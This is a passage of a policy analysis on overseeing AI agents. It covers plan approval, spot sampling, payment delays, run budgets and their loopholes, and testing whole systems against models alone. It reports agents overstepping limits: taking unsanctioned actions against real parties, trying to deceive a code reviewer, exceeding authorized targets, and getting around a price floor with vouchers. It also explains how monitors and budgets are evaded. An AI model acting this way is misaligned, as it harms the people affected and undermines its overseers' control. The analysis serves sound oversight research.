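The clinic has now given its patient list to an outside company. Each request had a good reason and would have looked normal to someone who had not seen the others. The assistant may not have been trying to leak the list, but an agent that was trying to could take the same steps.

Artzt and deVadoss argue more generally that a chain of steps can affect someone's job or credit even when each step looks minor. They add that errors compound when several agents share the work, since one agent may treat another's mistake as fact and act on it before any person has reviewed the whole chain. When different people approve different steps, as at the clinic, nobody sees the whole chain. A trigger for new permissions would have flagged the second step, but the office manager would still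 have needed to know what else was in the folder.

### Approving plans, taking samples and adding delays

People could approve a plan instead of each action. The clinic's receptionist would then see the copying, the sharing and the email together. This would also save time, since one review can cover dozens of steps. But an agent chooses its next step partly by observing the results of the last one, so an early plan may contain little about later steps. The scaffold would have to compare each action with the approved plan and request approval again when they differ.

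People may also trust a plan because it reads well. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people worked with language-model agents on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agents wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. The agents could work well when the plan was good and people took part in the execution where necessary, but people too easily trusted agents whose plans only seemed plausible. This favors combining approval of the plan with a few checkpoints during execution.

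A company could instead review a random sample of actions after they happen. The draft financial guidance includes periodic spot checks of AI output. If reviewers look at 5% of actions and recognize 70% of the harmful ones they see, the chance of catching at least one of *k* harmful actions is:

chance of catching one = 1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.7)^k

A random sample has a 3.5% chance of including a single harmful action and about a 51% chance of including at least one of 20. Sampling can therefore reveal a mistake that an assistant keeps making, but it is very unlikely to catch one large payment to a fraudster.

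Delays work better for large payments. The bank could hold any payment to a new account for 24 hours and send a notice to the supplier's old contact details. During that time, the payment can still be reversed, and the supplier, who is most likely to notice a fraud, can object. Nobody has to keep up with the agent's speed. But a delay protects only people who read the notice, and it is unsuitable for trading or for stopping a cyberattack.

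The draft guidance also proposed "AI-in-the-loop" oversight, in which AI monitors agents and alerts people to problems. This could help a few reviewers oversee many agents, and an AI monitor could compare the clinic's three requests more easily than two busy employees could. But a monitor built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes. Under the draft, institutions and individuals would remain accountable even where machines do most of the monitoring.

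### What an inspector could verify

An inspector could quite easily establish that approval occurred without knowing what the vendor or the manager intended. For each flagged payment, the log should show that a named person approved the same amount and account number before the payment was made. The inspector could compare the log with the bank's records, which the firm cannot edit, and could order a small test payment without approval to see whether the checkpoint stops it.

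It is harder to establish that anyone considered the request. The staffing formula gives a first indication. If a company reports 600 flagged actions an hour and employs two reviewers, they have at most 12 seconds for each decision. In its draft, the Financial Stability Board told firms to investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changes, since this could be rubber-stamping. Consistent approval could also mean that the agent is usually right. And a reviewer who opens each request and waits a minute without reading it would look careful in any log.

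The inspector could get better evidence by planting false requests. Airports similarly project images of fictional weapons into baggage scans. If the clerk rejects 35 of 50 planted payments, her detection rate is about 70%, give or take 13 percentage points. Planted requests may also keep her more alert, because she would see bad requests more often. But she may learn to recognize them, as a model can recognize a test. The inspector would also have to make them as convincing as the email that fooled the office assistant.

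## Do limits on run length and resources reduce the risk?

A run budget can stop a system after a set number of actions without anyone reviewing them, which helps because people can review only so many requests. It gives an agent some of the limits that the AI services Drexler describes have by definition, and it applies whether or not anyone intended the system to be an agent.

### What a budget can limit

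A budget can cover several resources at once. For the office assistant, it might look like this:

| Resource | Example limit | Where software enforces it | Harm it is meant to bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 tool calls per invoice | The scaffold | Endless loops and long chains of actions |
| Clock time | 5 minutes per invoice | The scaffold or the server | Damage that builds up while nobody is watching |
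| Computation | 100,000 tokens per invoice | The scaffold or the model's provider | Runaway bills and long searches for a way around an obstacle |
| Money | $5,000 a day to any new account | The bank | Financial loss |
| Credentials | A bank login that expires each evening | The bank | Use of access after the job is done |
| Parallel copies | 3 assistants at once | The scaffold or the server | The same mistake many times over |

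Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

The payment of $8,200 to the fraudster took five steps and less than a minute, so only the money limit would have stopped it. Limits on steps, time and computation are better suited to harm that accumulates, because they restrict how much a system does. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a case from late 2025 in which two of a team's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The team had set no budget or stopping condition.

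Ye and Tan distinguish soft from hard enforcement. Under soft enforcement, the scaffold shows the model its remaining budget and relies on it to economize. Under hard enforcement, the scaffold counts what the system has used after each action and blocks further actions once the budget runs out, even if the model ignores the limit. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trained agents to work within budgets but concluded that a strict budget still requires a cutoff.

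An agent can exceed even a hard token limit on its last call, because the scaffold can't count the tokens a call used until the call ends. In one of Ye and Tan's tests, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the software stopped it. A spending limit enforced by a bank doesn't have this problem, since the bank sees the amount before it pays.

Budgets may also make agents less useful. Ye and Tan had agents attempt 70 programming problems twice, once with no token limit and up to six rounds of revision, and once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds. Average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The drop in problems solved was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss. The limited agents also received updates on their remaining budget, so the experiment doesn't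 show how much of the saving came from the hard limits.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that stopping an agent may discard plans and knowledge it has built up. Stopping may also leave a job half done. If the office assistant stops after paying an invoice but before recording the payment, it may pay the same invoice again on its next run. The scaffold should therefore check that enough budget remains to finish an invoice before starting it.

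### Osogami's proposal

Osogami's basic rule is that an agent may take *T* steps by itself once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 steps have very low risk. He is mainly concerned with the risk of human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. Designers choose which actions an agent can take, so they can exclude any that would be catastrophic on their own, such as launching a nuclear weapon. But they cannot be sure what thousands or millions of individually harmless actions will add up to. An agent that needs more steps than the rule allows could consult a person and continue under careful supervision.

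This rule judges actions, whereas most research on safe machine learning judges states of the world. In the usual approach, the world is in state *s_t* when the agent takes action *a_t*, and it then moves to a new state with a certain probability:

p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Applying this formula *T* times gives the probability of each possible final state. A regulator who knew the starting state, all these probabilities and which states were dangerous could calculate the risk of any plan. In practice, nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list every state that could lead to a catastrophe. The agent's actions, however, are in its log. Osogami therefore considers only the sequence of actions:

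(a_0, a_1, …, a_{T−1})

The sequence must have low risk from every starting state that people would normally encounter without the agent. He admits this may look overly conservative, but suggests the starting state may not matter much in practice because some systems settle into the same pattern wherever they begin. He also concedes that real environments rarely do this. The starting state matters a great deal for the office assistant. "Update the account number, then pay the invoice" is right if the supplier has changed banks but wrong if a fraudster wrote the email.

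To get from *T* − 1 steps to *T*, Osogami assumes that risk changes gradually. Let *g(z)* be the unknown risk of a sequence *z*, on a scale where zero or less is acceptable, and let *d* be the distance between two sequences. He assumes that:

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ d(z, z′)

In the simplest version, *d* is the difference in length. If a sequence of 999 steps has a risk of −1 or lower, adding one step can raise the risk to 0 at most, which is still acceptable. The shorter sequence must therefore be safe by a margin, and we can't tell how large that margin was from a record of runs without accidents.

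Using length alone also gives any two sequences of the same length a distance of zero, so the formula implies that they are equally risky, which is clearly false. Osogami mentions finer measures of similarity that would avoid this, but they would be harder to write into a rule. He presents his proposal as a baseline for further research and says that empirical studies, not theory, must confirm its assumptions.

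Under the rule, a developer or deployer would give a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take, the longest sequence it may carry out alone, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami would allow them to count only actions that affect the outside world, such as payments and emails, and not internal reasoning steps. Different types of agent would have different limits. If several agents worked together, the regulator would treat all their connected actions as one "action graph" and apply the same rule to its size. He has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

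### Why not limit computation instead?

Osogami also considered limiting inference compute, which is the computation an agent uses while it runs. He rejected it as a sufficient measure for advanced agents for four reasons:

- Researchers know less about how inference compute affects ability than about how training compute does, and the effect depends on the task, the model and the method of reasoning.
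- Several parties can run copies of the same agent. If its search involves chance, more copies make it likelier that one finds the best solution, but also that one finds a harmful loophole.
- Stored results make it unclear where one run of inference ends.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself on the result of a long search and then produce the same plan almost immediately, with little computation.

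Counting actions deals well with the last problem, since an agent that has learned a shortcut still has to send each payment. It also avoids having to predict ability from computation. But the objection about parallel copies applies to limits on actions too. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a harmful loophole, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 copies will find one, however short each run is. It is also still hard to say where a run ends.

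### Does a shorter run mean less risk?

If every step has the same small chance *p* of causing harm, independently of the others, a run of *n* steps has the following risk:

chance of harm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a chance of 1 in 100,000 per step, the risk grows quickly:

| Steps | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63.2% |

On these assumptions, shorter runs do not reduce the total risk if the system does the same amount of work in more runs. Ten runs of 1,000 steps together have the same 9.5% chance of harm as one run of 10,000. A limit therefore helps only if the system does less in total or if something between runs reduces the risk, such as a person checking the results.

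Shorter runs help much more if steps become riskier as a run goes on. Suppose the chance of harm per step starts near zero and rises steadily to 1 in 50,000 at step 10,000, so the average is still 1 in 100,000. One run of 10,000 steps still has a 9.5% chance of harm, but ten runs of 1,000 steps have only a 1% chance in total, provided each one really starts afresh.

There is some evidence that risk rises with run length. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break safety instructions they received many turns earlier, even when nobody is trying to mislead them. GPT-5.5 did so at a rate of 11.5%. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared shorter and longer interactions across five models. In the category most directly about instability in long interactions, the rate of unsafe behavior rose from 62.9% to 80.0%. Across 14 other categories, it rose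 only from 30.9% to 35.5%, and some of that increase may simply be due to more chances to fail.

Shen and colleagues also prove that an agent will almost certainly break a constraint eventually unless the risk per step falls fast enough. If the chance of a violation at step *t* is 1/*t*, starting from the second step, the chance of getting through *n* steps safely is 1/*n*, which falls to 0.1% after 1,000 steps and keeps shrinking toward zero. If the chance of a violation is 1/*t*² instead, the chance of getting through *n* steps safely stays above 50%, however long the run. Stopping the agent is one response, but Shen and colleagues propose reminding it of the relevant constraints and checking each action before it happens.

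### How many safe runs are enough?

Osogami's rule requires evidence that shorter runs are safe, and rare harms need a great deal of it. If *n* independent runs have all gone well, the highest risk per run that is still plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the value of *q* that solves:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05, so q ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true risk per run were higher than about 3/*n*, *n* good runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After 300 good runs, the risk could still be about 1%. Showing that the risk is no more than one in a million would take about 3 million good runs. The office assistant handles 400 invoices a month, so one firm would need 625 years. 7,500 firms could do it in a month, but only by exposing their own suppliers to the risk.

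Osogami's simplest rule would require fresh evidence for every added step. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000, with 3 million runs at each length, would take 27 billion runs. A regulator could allow larger increases, but this would work only if risk changed gradually over the whole increase. A one-in-a-million risk per run may also be too high for a catastrophe, because a million runs would have a 63% chance of causing at least one.

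Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if the steps were independent. A system that plans chooses each step based on earlier ones. At the theater, for example, the system issued vouchers because the execution service had refused a lower price. An agent could collect passwords over 9,999 harmless steps and use them in the 10,000th. A limit of 9,000 steps would prevent that harm, but every test of up to 9,000 steps would show no problems, and those results would count as evidence for raising the limit.

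Separate runs of the same model aren't independent either. Osogami points out that an agent could behave well until a certain date, so 3 million runs before that date would not show how it behaves afterwards. Evaluation awareness adds another error that more tests of the same kind would not correct. Three million runs is therefore closer to a minimum than to a sufficient number.

### What counts as one run?

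A limit on each run may also do nothing to stop an agent that keeps starting new runs. The theater's scheduler begins a run every hour, and each run takes only one or two actions, so a limit of ten steps would never stop it, even though the system pursues the same goal all week.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers usually assess safety one task at a time, assuming the agent forgets everything afterwards. That reasoning fails when memory, permissions or scheduled triggers persist after a task ends. A stored login may work long after the user wanted access to end, and a malicious note saved in one session may influence an action weeks later.

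*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) distinguishes the amount of text a model can handle in one call, the lifetime of one process or session, the time between reviews by the person in charge, and the length of the whole task. A legislator could use any of them to define a run. The person's reviews are the most useful boundary for safety, because a system can restart without anyone checking its work. A run would then include everything the system has done since a person last reviewed its work and renewed its budget.

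To count this way, the software has to attach the budget to the task instead of the session.

| Situation | Budget for each session | Budget that follows the task |
|---|---|---|
| Memory survives into the next session | Starts again | Continues to count down |
| An agent hands work to another agent | The other agent gets its own | Both draw on the same amount |
| A new session resumes an unfinished job | Starts again | Only the remainder is available |

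Dividing a budget among agents is prone to errors. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, deducts whatever it gives to a second agent from the first agent's allowance, so that they cannot both spend it. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could hand over −$10 and end up with $10 more than before. Agents can also overspend a shared budget if two of them each see a balance of $10 and spend $8 at the same moment. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this kind of error with several agents, which exceeded their shared budget in all 30 trials. They never exceeded it when the budget was tracked by a counter that handled one request at a time.

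A budget that follows the task limits the total number of steps only under certain conditions. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that:

number of steps ≤ starting budget ÷ smallest cost of a step

A budget limits how long a system can run only if every step uses some of it and it never refills. If the clerk sets the theater's budget to renew automatically every Monday, the system can use only a certain amount each week but can run forever.

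The software also has to detect when two sessions belong to the same task. The theater's four vendors receive separate requests with nothing to connect them, and a user could rename an old task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face each had their own task and pooled their work on a message board, so even a perfect count for each task would not have shown the size of the joint effort.

An alternative is to attach the budget to whatever the agents use or could damage. The bank can count every payment from the firm's account without knowing which session or agent requested it. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a version of this in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, while the company was willing to risk $250,000 in total. When an alert about rising prices prompted all the agents to try to buy at once, every order was within its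 own limit, but together they exceeded the company's limit in all 300 simulated runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents and the same company limit, the factor was 48.

A shared account that checked each order beforehand kept all 300 runs within the company's limit. By the 3/*n* formula, the chance of a failure could still be about 1%, and Mohammadi's slightly different method gives 1.3%. Splitting a large order into small ones didn't get around this check, because the account counted money at risk rather than the number of orders. A breaker that stopped the agents only after losses reached the limit worked less well. When loss reports were delayed, losses reached 2.2 times the limit.

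The shared account also blocked all but 14% of the purchases that the alert had prompted. The account depends on correct estimates of how much each order could lose, and Mohammadi found that actual losses could exceed the limit when those estimates were wrong or did not account for losses with a common cause. These results come from a simulation, so they show that the idea can work but not how often it would work in a real company.

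### Knight Capital and Rule 15c3-5

Regulators of automated trading have required limits like these for years, regardless of what a program's designers meant it to do. The best-known failure happened on August 1, 2012, at Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker. The account below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

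Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An old part of the program counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, so the counter was a kind of run budget. Knight stopped using that part in 2003 but left it in place. In 2005 it moved the counter within the program and never tested whether the old part still stopped correctly. In 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, and customers' orders then activated the old part on that server.

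The code kept trading because it could no longer detect when an order was complete. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where these positions appeared, but it had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the trading. If the positions had grown evenly, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw them growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not display the limits or send alerts. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. Even an accurate warning is of little use if a person has to respond to it while the software makes well over a thousand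 trades a second.

The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, which applies to brokers with direct access to a market. The rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011) requires a broker to set financial limits in advance, for each customer and for the firm as a whole, and to have controls reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also try to block duplicate and mistaken orders. These financial controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify them every year. Because the rule applies on the basis of market access, the SEC didn't have to show that anyone at Knight had intended the trades or known that they would happen. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first enforcement action under the rule.

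The rule was already in force when Knight lost the money, so having a rule is not enough. The rule also lets brokers decide how large their limits should be. Mondaq, a legal news service, reports that under SEC staff guidance from 2014, brokers need only use "reasonable business judgment". FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists firms that set unreasonable limits, relied on separate controls without considering them together, or had no process for reversing temporary increases. An AI firm could make all of these mistakes with a run budget.

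Trading is also an easier case than most. Every order has a price and must pass through a licensed broker, so the regulator can set limits in money and hold the broker responsible. Setting a numerical limit on leaked medical records would be much harder, and an AI office assistant can send an email without going through any licensed company.

### Who could enforce a budget?

Osogami suggests that an agent could have the limit built into its goals, then track its own actions and shut down when it reaches the limit. This relies on the system that the limit is supposed to restrain, and research on budget-aware agents supports using an outside cutoff instead. Several companies could provide one, though each has access to only part of the system.

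| Who enforces it | What they can limit | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the scaffold | Steps, running time, subagents | Change the setting or write another loop |
| Provider of the model | Tokens and spending by each customer | Open another account or use another provider |
| Cloud operator | Computation, running time, number of copies | Move to another cloud or a private server |
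| Bank or other service the agent uses | Payments, orders, logins | Use a different service |

Makers of scaffolds could act quickly, because the basic controls already exist. Ye and Tan examined eight major frameworks for building agents and found that all offered limits on rounds and time, but none had a full system for setting cost budgets and dividing them between agents. A legal duty to switch on sensible limits by default would help people like the theater's clerk, who would probably never think to set them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that whoever runs the software coordinating several agents oversee the whole chain. But anyone who can edit that software can remove its limits.

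Model providers can enforce a limit on their own servers, where the customer's code cannot bypass it, but they have less information about what the customer's system is doing. Anthropic, for instance, cannot reliably tell which of a customer's requests belong to the same run. Limits on answer length can also miss hidden reasoning. Khan found that some providers charge for reasoning that these limits don't cover.

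Khan describes a stronger control at Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which can automatically cut off access when a session exceeds its budget. Bedrock cannot set separate budgets for the agents within a session or count what a customer spends with other providers. Neither kind of company could limit a model running on the customer's own computer.

Companies already have a financial reason to prevent some of these failures. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents that exceeded their budgets, from 21 software projects between 2023 and 2026. The most severe cost one user about $2,150. Khan searched for such failures, so the collection shows that they recur but not how common they are. The people running these agents paid for the mistakes themselves. People have less reason to set a limit when someone else would bear the loss, so a legal requirement would add the most in those cases.

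The service that the agent acts on may have both the reason and the information to enforce a limit. The theater's execution service, for example, could have refused to issue more than $200 of discounts in a week without the manager's approval. That would have stopped the vouchers after a few sales, even though nobody at the service knew that a scheduler was sending the requests.

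## Should regulators test whole systems instead of models?

A bank's spending limit works whatever system sends the payments, but a regulator who wants to predict a system's behavior has to test it. The regulator can test the model alone or the whole system. Testing the model alone is simpler, because thousands of customers may share one model. But the office assistant that paid a fraudster was a model connected to a mailbox, a database and a bank account. An examiner who only chatted with the model would have learned little about the assistant's payments.

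### From the model to the system

Suppose an examiner asks the assistant's model whether it would send money to an account it could not verify, and the model answers no. At the firm, however, the model has tools that let it act on a mistake instead of only describing one. Its memory may contain a false account number from last week's email, which now looks like the firm's own record. Its permissions determine whether a clerk sees the payment. Another model may have summarized the email and left out the suspicious part. But safeguards such as a filter at the bank could block the payment even if the model got everything wrong.

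*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "scaffold-generalization" for the assumption that a model's answers predict how an agent built on it will act. The paper argues against this assumption, partly because a model inside a scaffold receives much longer and more complex inputs than a questionnaire contains. It describes its evidence as preliminary and the question as still open.

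The scaffold can matter a great deal, at least for skill. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player must explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In September 2026, the foundation that runs the benchmark published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds. The standard scaffold gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The other uses context management designed by the model's provider, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other.

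Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had already found a likely reason while investigating the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the standard scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing these two settings raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of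 Astra support the same conclusion.

ARC Prize uses the standard scaffold to compare models on equal terms and the other to see what a model can do with its provider's own features, so neither gives the single correct score. A regulator worried about what customers' agents can do needs the second kind of result and must not compare it with scores from the standard scaffold. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard scaffold.

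Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made the general point early. They reviewed five ways to improve a finished model: tools, better prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several candidate answers, and further training on better data. To compare them, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same improvement:

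compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Here *C* is the computation used to train the model, and *C′* is the computation needed to match the improved performance by training alone. For example, a small model called Toolformer learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much computation, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation.

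Most of the improvements in the review raised performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single figure, and many of the gains applied only to certain tasks. But the consequence for regulators doesn't depend on the exact figures. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, but many people can add tools to one after an examiner has tested it.

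### Does the scaffold always matter this much?

The scaffold's effect on scores varies across programming tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in one benchmark with a standardized scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which changing the scaffold moved scores by 27.4 percentage points, almost as much as the 29.4 points from changing the model.

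*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, found a much smaller scaffold effect. Scaffolds explained only 0.3% of the variation in success, compared with 2.7% for models and 32% for tasks. The gap between scaffolds may also be shrinking. In figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, compared with 73.2% to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5.

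A plausible explanation is that a scaffold matters most when it adds or removes something the task requires. The simplest scaffold in the 642-task comparison gave the model a command line, which can do most of what the other scaffolds' extra tools do. In the puzzle games, the standard scaffold removed the model's memory of its own reasoning. Connecting an office assistant to a bank account is more like the puzzle games, because even a highly skilled model can't pay an invoice without access to money.

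These tests all measure skill, and an agent can be skillful without being safe. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models for bias, truthfulness, excessive refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), both directly and through three scaffolds. Across 60,112 scored answers, two scaffolds changed average safety scores by less than two percentage points. The third, which splits a question into parts for separate workers and combines their answers, lowered the average by 7.3 points.

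With the third scaffold, the rate at which models resisted sycophancy barely changed on average, but it fell 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose 18.8 points for Llama 4. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test.

The test's format may explain part of the 7.3-point drop. Most questions were multiple choice, and splitting them up often removed the answer options that the workers needed. In a trial with 50 questions, the loss was 28 points with this scaffold but only 4 points with a similar one whose workers saw the whole question. The study also measured answers, not actions such as payments. It is good evidence that a scaffold can change a model's safety score, but weak evidence about how often an agent would do harm.

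### Tests with the safeguards switched off

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack only simulated networks. To test the limits of what the models could do, AISI left internet access on and switched off the developers' usual filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* counted 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organizations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

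AISI notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, so the 8% rate may not hold for products on sale. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not complete the task by legitimate means, and AISI doesn't yet know to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional. Still, the runs show that a model can do such things without anyone telling it to, and that a customer should not rely on the model alone to prevent them. Although nobody could buy the test configuration, it was a real system that affected real people.

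OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports another test of this kind, based on the Hugging Face incident. When tasks were difficult or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI was testing a product it was launching. It also tested the older model without the usual safeguards, so customers can't infer from the 48% how often that product would have misbehaved.

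An examiner should run the same tasks with and without the product's safeguards. The results with safeguards show what customers get, and the difference between the two sets of results shows how much depends on safeguards that someone might remove or get around. Realistic tests also need limits. AISI is now adding tighter network controls and software that monitors a test as it runs and can block actions outside the test's scope.

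### What a system-level evaluation would contain

An examiner could test the office assistant in a copy of the firm, with a fake bank and a mailbox of realistic messages, some of them from fraudsters. The score would be the amount of money that went to the wrong accounts, whatever the model said about its caution. The report would need to specify at least the following:

| What to specify | Example for the office assistant | Change that should require a new test |
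|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model version, instructions, tools, memory and safeguards | A new model or tool, or one safeguard fewer |
| Permissions | Editing supplier records and paying up to $10,000 without a clerk | A higher limit or one approval step fewer |
| Length of run | A month of invoices, with memory kept throughout | Much longer runs |
| Other agents | A supplier's invoicing agent | Contact with a new kind of agent |
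| Surroundings | One office whose staff know the suppliers | Use by the public or in a very different business |

The last row matters because even an unchanged system can do well in one place and badly in another. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine. In Anthropic's offices, a later version with better oversight tools and a second AI agent as its "CEO" did much better than the first. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

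The examiner would also have to repeat each test. In one set of difficult tasks in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), switching scaffolds typically changed the results of 13% of the tasks, but so did rerunning the same scaffold. An examiner who tested two configurations once each could easily mistake chance for a difference in safety.

Deciding when to test again is harder. *What Does a Harness Buy?* reports that popular scaffolds have more than two new releases a day. The certificates that Feng and colleagues propose, which would expire with every change, would therefore often last less than a day. A regulator could instead require a full test only for the kinds of change in the table, and a short set of standard tasks for other changes.

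A system's behavior can change without a new release. After six months of saving notes about suppliers, the assistant may act differently even though nobody has edited its software. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, distinguishing adaptation that a provider anticipated from a substantial modification is an unsolved problem for companies. A rule could avoid part of this problem by also requiring a new test after a fixed period, or when the system's log shows an unusual pattern of actions.

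### 20,480 configurations

The number of possible systems grows much faster than the number of parts. If a customer can switch each of ten tools on or off, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. A choice of five models and four permission settings raises the total to 1,024 × 5 × 4, or 20,480, and an eleventh tool would double it.

Nobody could thoroughly test all 20,480 configurations. *When Agents Fail* (2026) compared three models in four scaffolds on six benchmarks, using 35,472 scheduled attempts, or 2,956 for each pairing of model and scaffold. At that rate, testing every configuration would take about 60 million attempts, so an examiner has to choose which ones to test.

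**Worst-case testing** focuses on the most dangerous configurations. The examiner could run only five tests, giving each of the five models all ten tools and no approval step. If all five passed, the other configurations should be safe too, but only if adding a tool or permission never makes a system safer. Some tools might do so. For example, if one tool checks whether an account number belongs to the supplier, a customer who left it out would have a riskier system than any the examiner had tested. It is also not always obvious which setting makes a model strongest. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none.

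The worst case should therefore include every tool that can cause harm and none that prevent it. Many products would fail, including some whose customers all use safer settings. But the vendor could then make the dangerous combination impossible, for example by requiring approval for every payment, and retake the test.

**Sampled testing** estimates how common harmful configurations are. If an examiner picks 300 at random and finds no problem, about 205 of the 20,480 could still be harmful under the 3/*n* formula for safe runs. Choosing configurations in proportion to how many customers use them would be more useful, but it would make rare and dangerous ones even less likely to appear.

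An examiner could also choose the sample so that every pair of settings appears together at least once, which can take as few as 20 configurations. But the office assistant's mistake required four things together: reading email, editing supplier records, making payments and having no approval step. If five of the 20 configurations had no approval step, and each of those five had a 50% chance of including each tool, the chance that at least one had all three tools would be only about 49%.

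**Modular testing** checks each part separately, then the connections between parts. It works well for firm limits. If the bank refuses every payment above $5,000 to a new account, the examiner can verify this once, and the result holds for any model that sends the order. But modular testing is a poor way to check behavior that arises from combining the parts. The theater's execution service would have passed a test of its $10 minimum price, yet the system used vouchers to get around the minimum. The workers in Gringras's third scaffold could each do their own job correctly and still produce a worse answer together, because they never received the whole question.

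The three methods can cover some of each other's gaps. For the office assistant, an examiner could check the bank's limits separately, test the worst case, with mail, supplier records and payments all connected, and then sample the configurations that customers use.

### Who tests a system that nobody meant to build?

*AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that when an agent is built on another company's model, EU regulators have both the model and the system to regulate. Different companies may be responsible for each, and the company with more expertise usually knows less about the setting where the agent is used. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many hands" problem and argue that requiring providers to share information does not adequately solve it.

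At the theater, not even a customer knew that a system existed. The four vendors could each test their own service, but none could test the combination. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act can transfer a provider's duties to a customer who changes a system's purpose, but a box-office clerk doesn't have the staff to run thousands of tests.

Legally requiring the scheduler's vendor to test what customers connect to it would be unreasonable for a simple timer that people also use to water plants or back up files. But a vendor that markets its scheduler for AI services could publish a few combinations it has tested. The execution service has one advantage over the vendor, which is that the system can't change a price or issue a voucher without the service. If an account starts sending commands every hour, day and night, the service could ask whether a person still approves them.

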